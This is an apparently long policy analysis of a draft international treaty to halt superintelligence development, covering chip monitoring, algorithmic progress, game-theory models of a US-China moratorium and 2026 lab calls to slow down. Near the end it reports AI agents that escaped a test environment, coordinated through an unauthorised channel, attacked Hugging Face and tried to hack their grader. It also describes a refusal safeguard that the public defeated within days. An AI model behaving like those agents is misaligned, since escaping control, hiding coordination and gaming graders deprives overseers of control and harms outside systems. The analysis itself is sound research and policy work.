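Large clusters are easy to find because they use so much power. A single H100 uses about as much as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. An appendix to the draft suggests that inspectors begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those of more than 1,000 by the tenth and those of more than 100 by the hundredth. It allows two years for the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline in the treaty itself.

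New chips are easier to track than old ones because their production depends heavily on two companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to its declared facility.

Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

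### Why a compute limit weakens

These measures limit only how much computation goes into a model. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after two years a run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve what once took 9 × 10²⁴.

Scher's team uses that threefold rate, but more recent estimates are mostly higher and very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of computing power, they looked at three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each containing models of different sizes trained in the same way. On average, ability rose by 0.168 points whenever training compute grew by a factor of about 2.7 (the mathematical constant e). Among leading models in general, ability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 points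 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The true factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, mainly because the three LLaMA generations give such different estimates. The first two imply factors of about 5 and 4, and the third implies 20. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the most efficient algorithms at each date, they got a central estimate of 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Barnett cites estimates of up to 60.

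The table applies some of these rates to the draft's limits.

| Efficiency gain per year | What 10²⁴ operations are worth after two years | Time until a model that now takes 10²⁴ needs only 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 years |

The last column shows the more serious problem, because nobody needs permission for a run below 10²². If states kept lowering the limits to compensate, even at the threefold rate the 16-chip rule would have to become a five-chip rule after one year and a one-chip rule after about two and a half. Home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be a concern, but Scher's team doubts that anyone could monitor them and thinks it would be wrong to try.

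Averages may also be a poor guide to algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the gains at the scale of 2023, measured logarithmically, to the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. At that scale the change made training about 350 times as efficient. One invention could therefore undo a compute limit with little warning. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ operations, total progress might be only 20-fold, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over a decade. This suggests that better algorithms help small computers less than the averages imply. But 10¹⁶ is a million times smaller than the draft's lower limit, so the finding offers little reassurance.

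All these rates come from a period when developers could test ideas on ever larger models. A treaty that stopped such tests would probably slow progress, though nobody knows by how much.

### Limits on research

For these reasons, the draft also restricts research, a step its authors call "normally a bad idea". The restrictions cover research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods of spreading training over many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, could continue.

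To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors think this is feasible because leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. They also suggest that AI researchers who lost their jobs under the treaty might need support like that given to former Soviet nuclear scientists. From 1994 an international centre helped those scientists find peaceful work so that they would not sell their knowledge.

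### Inspection and enforcement

A member that suspected a hidden data centre could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agreed by consensus, the country concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The consensus rule means that the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. For evidence about each other, they would have to rely on their intelligence services and on whistleblowers, whom members would protect and offer asylum.

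Members would not supply AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions. After that, the treaty would permit "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. One member could act alone on credible evidence, but it would have to publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping, and it could not use the operation to seize territory or change a government. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

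A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The remaining members could still attack it later if it worked towards superintelligence.

### The stages

Scher's team accepts that governments are not ready to sign anything like this and describes one way they might get there.

1. The United States and China declare that neither will be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems, and begin tracking chips.
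2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems each year and notify each other of major training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them, while other countries join in.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and concentration of power.
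6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

Arms control has often developed in this way, but slowly. The 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union took nine years of intermittent talks. If the draft treaty took as long to negotiate and algorithms improved sixfold each year, its limits would be useless long before anyone signed it.

### What the treaty would not catch

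The authors believe their plan would work if governments adopted it soon, but they acknowledge gaps. A few researchers with ordinary computers could explore new approaches to AI without attracting attention. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be hard to find, and smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The limits also don't cover ways of improving an existing model's performance without changing its weights, such as better prompts or more computing time per answer.

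Covert government projects are even harder to police. The authors expect intelligence agencies to notice a large one but acknowledge that states may refuse to open military sites to inspectors. A government that suspected a rival of cheating might then have to either risk the rival succeeding or take the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence itself.

### When to lift a halt

The draft suggests conditions for ending the halt but sets no formal test. Alignment researchers might first need a record of solving problems over several years and a consensus that their methods work. States might also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored AI project.

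In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) finds that comparable treaties on weapons and the environment mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave, and that none specifies what achievement would end the treaty. He grades seven possible exit conditions on four criteria. In his order of importance, a good condition should accurately reflect the real danger despite attempts at manipulation, leave states some control over their own decisions, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties.

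| Exit condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
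| States agree the conditions later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The fourth option's medium grade for accuracy seems generous. If weak models cause no harm, that is only weak evidence about stronger ones, as Finke himself says.

Finke recommends limiting the treaty to five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could withdraw with four months' notice, which would let members respond if an outsider started to catch up. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took roughly that long to complete. The proposal is a sensible way to begin negotiations, but it postpones the hardest part, which is deciding the conditions.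 Until they are written, Finke can't grade his preferred option on accuracy, the criterion he considers most important.

A halt could end too soon if developers learned to pass the test without removing the danger. Finke describes an attempt to make a model refuse harmful requests. After 3,000 hours of paid testing, no tester had defeated the safeguard in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon. A premature end would be especially dangerous under MIRI's plan, because members would keep their chips and could restart large training runs quickly. Rebuilding might take a decade or more if they destroyed the chips and the supply chain, but the plan avoids this to preserve the benefits of running existing models.

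A halt could also last forever. The MIRI treaty has no expiry date, and both the United States and China must consent to any amendment, so either could keep the limits in place to hold back the other. Opponents of AI could stage incidents if the halt could end only in their absence, and a country could refuse to join a global project if the halt depended on that project being formed. Researchers would also have to build their record of success mostly on models below the limit, and a sceptic could always reply, as MIRI does now, that success with weak systems doesn't prove much about strong ones.

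If the danger is real, ending the halt too soon is a worse mistake than ending it too late, because nobody can undo the release of a superintelligence that has escaped control. States can still lift a halt that has gone on too long, although that will not help the people who died waiting. This favours MIRI's rule that the halt continues unless the leading powers agree otherwise. But Finke notes that states are less likely to join a treaty that leaves them no plausible way out, and more likely to violate it.

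### Intrusion, power and war

Under the treaty, foreign officials could question AI researchers about their work, and the researchers' own governments could punish them for publishing a better training method. In a footnote, the drafters suggest that states might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity. They note in the treaty's defense that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow powers and openness would reduce abuse. The comparison is limited, because few people outside government and its contractors ever needed to know how to build a bomb, while a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. The intrusion would also tend to grow, because inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters whenever forbidden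 research leaked.

A second objection is that the treaty gives too much power to those who enforce it. A university in India or Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both Washington and Beijing, and the two governments would receive all the information the technical body collected. Scher's team replies that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That is a good answer to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less persuasive to a country that would have no vote on the council and no right to build its own systems. Scher's team kept the council small so that it could act quickly, and suggests that other powerful states might join later.

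The treaty could also start a war. The authors say that force must be a last resort, that a credible threat should make it unnecessary, and that clear rules would help prevent abuse. They also want members to agree not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression. But members would be most likely to attack countries outside the treaty, which would have made no such promise. A data centre built for weather forecasting or ordinary commercial AI can look much like one built for a forbidden training run, so a member might bomb the wrong target. The authors cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as a precedent. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. They also cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

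## Whether rival states would keep to a moratorium

MIRI's draft treaty would work only if the United States and China both kept to it, and each would have a reason not to. The United States could pull ahead by continuing to build more powerful AI if China stopped, and would fall behind if it stopped while China continued. Continuing looks better in both cases, and Chinese leaders can reason the same way, so a moratorium would give the lead to whichever side was less careful. People who make this race objection may accept that superintelligence is dangerous and that everyone would be safer if everyone stopped, but they don't believe that either government could risk falling behind.

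### Why second place might be intolerable

A country that comes second in most technologies loses some money and prestige. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that AI is different. On this view, recursive self-improvement would make a small lead grow, and the leader would then apply its AI to weapons. If it could shoot down every incoming missile, or disable a rival's nuclear forces with a cyberattack, it could disarm the rival with little harm to itself and stop it from ever catching up. Strategists call this ability a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of a few months might be enough to get one.

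The objection has powerful supporters in the United States. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. In September 2026, as Rendall and colleagues report, Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Companies have used the argument too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In its complaint about a one-country moratorium, the American Enterprise Institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

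### A game for two states

Whether carrying on really is better either way depends on how dangerous it is. Suppose that a state which builds superintelligence alone has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that costs each state L. Otherwise it gains V. If its rival has stopped, a state that also stops gets nothing and loses nothing, while a state that builds can expect

(1 − p)V − pL

Stopping is better when this is negative, that is, when p is greater than V/(V + L). With V = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10 per cent. All the numbers in this game are illustrative.

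Suppose the rival builds. Let D be the harm to a state of living under a rival that has won, and let q be the risk of catastrophe when both states build in a hurry, with each equally likely to win. A state that stops can then expect −(1 − p)D − pL, and one that builds can expect (1 − q)(V − D)/2 − qL. The table shows what one state can expect if D is 1, p is 15 per cent and q is 20 per cent.

| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
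|---|---|---|
| State stops | 0 | −2.2 |
| State builds | −0.5 | −1.8 |

A state does better to stop if its rival stops, but to build if its rival builds, because it is then in danger anyway and building at least gives it a chance of winning. Mutual stopping is therefore stable, since neither state gains by leaving it, but so is mutual racing. Fear could still lead both states to race, though they would much prefer to stop together.

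The race objection applies to a different case, such as when p is 5 per cent and q is 10 per cent. Each state would then do better to build whatever its rival did, so both would end up at −0.9 when they could have had 0 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If p were 15 per cent and q were above about 24 per cent, a state would do better to stop even if its rival built. Each government acts on its own estimate of the risk, so one that puts p at 5 per cent may build while its rival, which puts it at 15 per cent, hopes for a moratorium.

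In the case shown in the table, a state should stop if it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to stop, which doesn't require much trust. But D was only 1 in that case, and Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials may think like those who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War. If a rival's victory were as bad as the catastrophe, so that D was 9, mutual stopping would still be stable, but each state would have to be at least 89 per cent sure that the other would stop. So in this game, a great fear of losing makes good verification much more important, but it doesn't make a moratorium irrational.

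### When self-interest favours stopping

Roussel and colleagues built a more detailed version of this game in May 2026 to answer the claim that a moratorium must go against a state's interests. Each of two states either races or pauses. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure loosely based on expert surveys, while a state that wins after pausing has none. The more capable state is more likely to win, but racing against a rival that has paused improves a state's chances. A safe victory is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and losing control is a loss of C for both states.

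A mutual pause is stable if, for each state,

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

where P is the state's chance of losing if both pause. The remaining term, σ, controls how far luck can overcome a lead in capability. When σ is 0.1 and the states are evenly matched, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. When it is 0.2, racing helps less. The table uses the formulas to work out how large C must be for evenly matched states.

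| | Mutual pause is stable | A state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If the winner takes all and σ is 0.1, a mutual pause is stable once losing control is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Human extinction would surely be that bad. But mutual racing is also stable until losing control is 8.9 times as bad as winning is good, so between 1.6 and 8.9 the outcome depends on trust. Pausing becomes more attractive when the winner's prize is smaller or luck plays a larger role.

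A large lead causes a different problem, which is that the leader may pause while the laggard races. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both states pause, it has little reason to take risks and will pause, even against a racing rival, once C reaches about 1. The laggard can raise its chance from 10 to 33 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, so it won't pause until C reaches about 3.7.

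Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, so the conditions for a moratorium may be closer to being met than people assume. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter, a US executive order on AI safety, and the summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration about the risks. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration published a plan for winning the race. They acknowledge that their model covers only two states and a single decision, leaves out electoral politics, and assumes that the race ends when one side wins. More competitors would probably make a moratorium harder to sustain. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which wants the moratorium.

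A more serious problem is that, in the formulas, two states that both pause still compete, and one of them still wins, with no risk at all. That is closer to a perfectly safe race than to a moratorium under which nobody gets superintelligence for decades. If a mutual halt brought neither state anything, as in the simple game above, a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe would keep a state from cheating only if catastrophe were at least 5.7 times as bad as victory was good. This threshold is higher than the earlier figure of 1.6. Many people would say that extinction is far worse than that, but a government that thought "loss of control" meant a very bad cyberattack might not agree that the threshold was met.

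### What a pause could achieve, alone or together

A state that joins a moratorium has to decide again every month whether to stay, but both games treat stopping as a single decision. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds time by modelling a leading country and a follower through the "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The main assumptions are as follows.

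- At full speed, the leader gets through the takeoff period in 18 months.
- The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped.
- Compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. Because extra compute brings diminishing returns, the capacity for research doubles every 12 months.
- If the leader goes at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe from its own AI is 75 per cent. If both countries race, the total chance is 80 per cent.

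The length of the takeoff, the follower's lag and catch-up time, and the 75 per cent risk come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents them as a scenario rather than estimates.

Catching up takes twice as long as the lag because the follower gets 81 per cent of its early progress by copying what the leader has already worked out. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows there is less to copy, so the follower has to rely increasingly on its own research, which is only about 13 per cent as fast as the leader's at the same date and level of capability.

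The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe under several policies. Countries that pause continue their safety research. In the middle column, the first country to finish its AI ends the danger from the other's, perhaps by blocking its development. In the right-hand column, both countries continue until each has finished.

| Policy | First to finish ends the danger | Both countries finish |
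|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Leader alone slows down throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Leader alone caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

If the first country to finish ends the danger, a lone pause lowers the risk to 29 per cent, almost as far as a mutual pause of the same length, which lowers it to 27 per cent. But the leader has to restart after 12 months or the follower will overtake it. Two countries that pause together can wait longer, and after 36 months the risk falls to 2.3 per cent. If the first to finish does not end the danger, the risk is much higher (right-hand column), because the follower does less safety research and still has to pass through the dangerous stage. In that case a mutual pause achieves much less unless the countries also agree on what happens when it ends.

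Surprisingly, capping the monthly risk makes the world more dangerous than racing does. If the leader had no rival, the cap would lower its risk from 75 to 65 per cent. But the cap slows the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period, when AI is most capable, which gives the follower time to catch up with a dangerous system of its own. Gan finds a similar but smaller effect, 87 per cent, when the leader makes its researchers use older models. Staged development also slows work most as capability rises, so there is reason for concern if only one country adopts it. Slowing down from the start avoids most of this problem. For that option, the table assumes that 5 per cent of compute goes to capability research instead of 50, and 25 per cent to safety.

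### Why an agreement has a clock

During a mutual pause neither country's AI improves, so the leader keeps the same lead. But both countries keep adding chips. A follower that cheats in the second year has more compute than it had on the first day, so it needs less time to catch up. The leader then has less time to notice and respond.

Gan calculates whether the countries would keep the agreement. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 per cent, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying.

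| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

At a detection rate of 0.0319 per month, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to discover a violation. By month 24 they would have to be about twice as quick, and each country would pay about twice as much for monitoring. The payoff in the last column falls below 1.0 at month 18.9, after which both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, which would last about three times that long.

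That date depends heavily on numbers that Gan chose for the example. The next table changes one of them at a time.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
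| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
| The takeoff period lasts 36 months | 19.1 |

The 31.8-month figure reflects the example's planned 36-month pause. By then, so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart before a cheating follower could catch up. The most worrying case is a follower with equal compute, which would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause. No agreement could begin in that case unless monitoring became cheaper, though halving its cost would be enough. China and the United States may therefore find an agreement harder to sustain as they become more evenly matched, which is an argument for negotiating early.

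Gan assumes that compute will keep growing, but a treaty could limit chip production or, as MIRI's draft would, keep new chips in monitored data centres. Either measure could slow or even stop progress towards AGI, though secret improvements in algorithms would speed it up again.

The example is too optimistic in some ways. A 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating a bad choice, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of success. Few governments would risk their survival on those odds. To keep a cheat's chance of success to 10 per cent, even on the first day, inspectors would need a detection rate of 0.19 per month, more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for.

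The threat to restart may also lack credibility. The payoffs are based on a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but the risk in Gan's simulations is 80 per cent. At that level, a leader that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused, so the threat would not deter a rival that knew this. Safety research during the pause eventually lowers the risk of racing enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement then holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

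In another respect, the example is too pessimistic, because it assumes that a follower has won once it passes the paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader still finishes the takeoff period first after the scheduled restart. A follower therefore benefits from cheating only if a temporary lead is very valuable in itself.

### Whether racing is wise

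Some critics accept that a race is possible but deny that a sensible state would want to join one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from payoffs that a supporter of racing could accept: 4 for racing alone, 3 each if nobody races, 2 each if both do, and 0 for a state whose rival races alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. They then argue that two of these payoffs are too high.

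They cut the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely and solving alignment would prevent only one of them. A state could use well-aligned AI to seize power, for example, or start a war to stop a rival from getting it. Racing also undermines the safety research that is supposed to make it tolerable. Finding that a model is dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it, and legislation and diplomacy don't get any faster.

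They also cut the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring dominance. A rival slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion might quickly produce a huge lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case nobody would win.

With both corrections, racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. But a state whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. On these numbers, racing never does worse than restraint and sometimes does better, which is a problem for a paper that argues against racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that cooperation brings its own benefits, such as shared safety research, and that a state's choice affects what its rival does. They take no position on what a state should do if it is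 certain its rival will race regardless, which they consider unrealistic. They also note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would make racing less attractive than it appears from their numbers.

A state could also try to deter a rival from racing. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states threaten to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence, first covertly and, as a last resort, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain some time. But if data centres became too secure to sabotage, missiles would be the only option left, and a government that misread what was happening in a data centre might start a nuclear war.

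Rendall and colleagues worry that a race could lead to war even without such threats. They say it would put pressure on governments to let AI make military decisions, including nuclear ones. Neither side could count the other's AI capabilities as it counts missiles, so both might enter a war expecting to win. They add that a race would raise tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories, which the United States and China might already go to war over.

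### Whether there is a race at all

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in July 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. They argued that in a real race, one would not expect governments to invest so little in frontier AI, researchers to keep moving between countries, or developers to publish the weights of many leading models. As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought that China did not seem determined to race to superintelligence. They note that the United States has allowed exports of advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were in a race for survival. They also cite the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China is racing for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States.

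Many of those people have something to gain from it. A company that says China is about to overtake it can give a patriotic reason for lighter regulation. According to Abiri, the argument persists because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. He also argues that deregulation doesn't bring a lasting lead, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. This is good evidence against sacrificing safety for a small lead, but it also weakens the case for the United States stopping alone, since a rival that close would soon be in front.

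A claim can be true even if the people making it have a motive to exaggerate. Alibaba does plan to build superintelligence, and the Chinese government could start racing at any time, even if it isn't racing now. Statements by Chinese officials and experts about their aims are therefore important evidence. But if China isn't yet racing, American talk of a race could lead it to start, because each side's best choice may depend on what it expects the other to do.

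### What a lead is good for

Aschenbrenner's case for racing was partly about safety. If the United States were well ahead, he argued, it could use some of its lead for extra alignment work at the critical moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A country level with its rival couldn't risk slowing down at all.

Gan's model gives this some support. In the model, a leader with a six-month lead can pause alone for up to 12 months and reduce the risk from 80 to 29 per cent, if the first to finish can end the danger. But the pause uses up the whole lead, so the leader must know when to pause and will have no lead left if it misjudges the timing.

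The leading country must also be willing to use its lead to slow down and work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also doubt that China would stand by while the United States pulled ahead, and warn that a monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator in the country that held it.

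A country can also lengthen its lead by making its work harder to copy, without working any faster. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's advances lets the leader pause for about 15 months instead of 12 and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 29 to 18 per cent.

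## The laboratories' 2026 proposals to slow down without stopping

A company that would lose too much by stopping may still be able to slow down, especially if its rivals do too. The idea goes back at least to OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested a collective agreement to limit how much frontier AI could improve each year but gave no figure. In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed more specific plans, and both companies delayed some of their own work. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) argues for slowing down now because AI has begun to speed up AI development and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

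### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, roughly 80 per cent according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), with a lot of uncertainty.

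Anthropic's researchers mostly used their models as assistants in this work, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If AI did 55 per cent of the work of building a model, and did it 12 times as fast, while the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, took as long as before, the whole job would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half the original time. The company might therefore only have doubled its speed, even if the employees were right about their own productivity.

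METR's estimate relies on benchmarks made up of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in messier work, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. To allow for such uncertainty, METR gave an overall range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi notes that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released.

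Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason to withhold them, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgement. There are some grounds for trusting that judgement. METR takes no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models, and according to Zvi its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also criticised Anthropic, concluding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

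Anthropic's own estimates are slightly lower. Zvi cites one of at least 1.5 times, published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and a later one of about 1.7 times, published with Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own assessment of whether it had.

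Evidence from OpenAI is weaker. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported a steep acceleration in 2026 but attributed it mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. It is also unclear whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation and it had little confidence in that conclusion. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that AI research is rapidly becoming more automated, but are less sure how much this will speed up improvements in AI's abilities or whether it will create severe risks.

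### The attack on Hugging Face

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from an isolated test environment. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing a METR investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the attack.

The damage was minimal, but the agents' group behavior alarmed Amodei. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worried that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, so he urged every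 developer to act as if this incident had been its own.

His timetable is speculative, and developers may be able to train this particular behaviour out of their models. Astra never attacked the systems around it in OpenAI's tests, but its intended successor did worse on safety, so newer models aren't reliably safer. Amodei's argument needs only that abilities are growing quickly and that nobody can yet count on alignment to keep up.

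In an essay on 6 September, a few days after OpenAI launched Astra, Pachocki similarly called for extreme caution and for voluntary slowdowns until the laboratories had common safety standards.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They included Amodei, Pachocki, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. Many more people inside the leading laboratories had therefore endorsed the possibility of a slowdown than had supported the 2023 call for a pause. The signatories asked the government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow automated AI research, but they didn't ask for a slowdown to begin.

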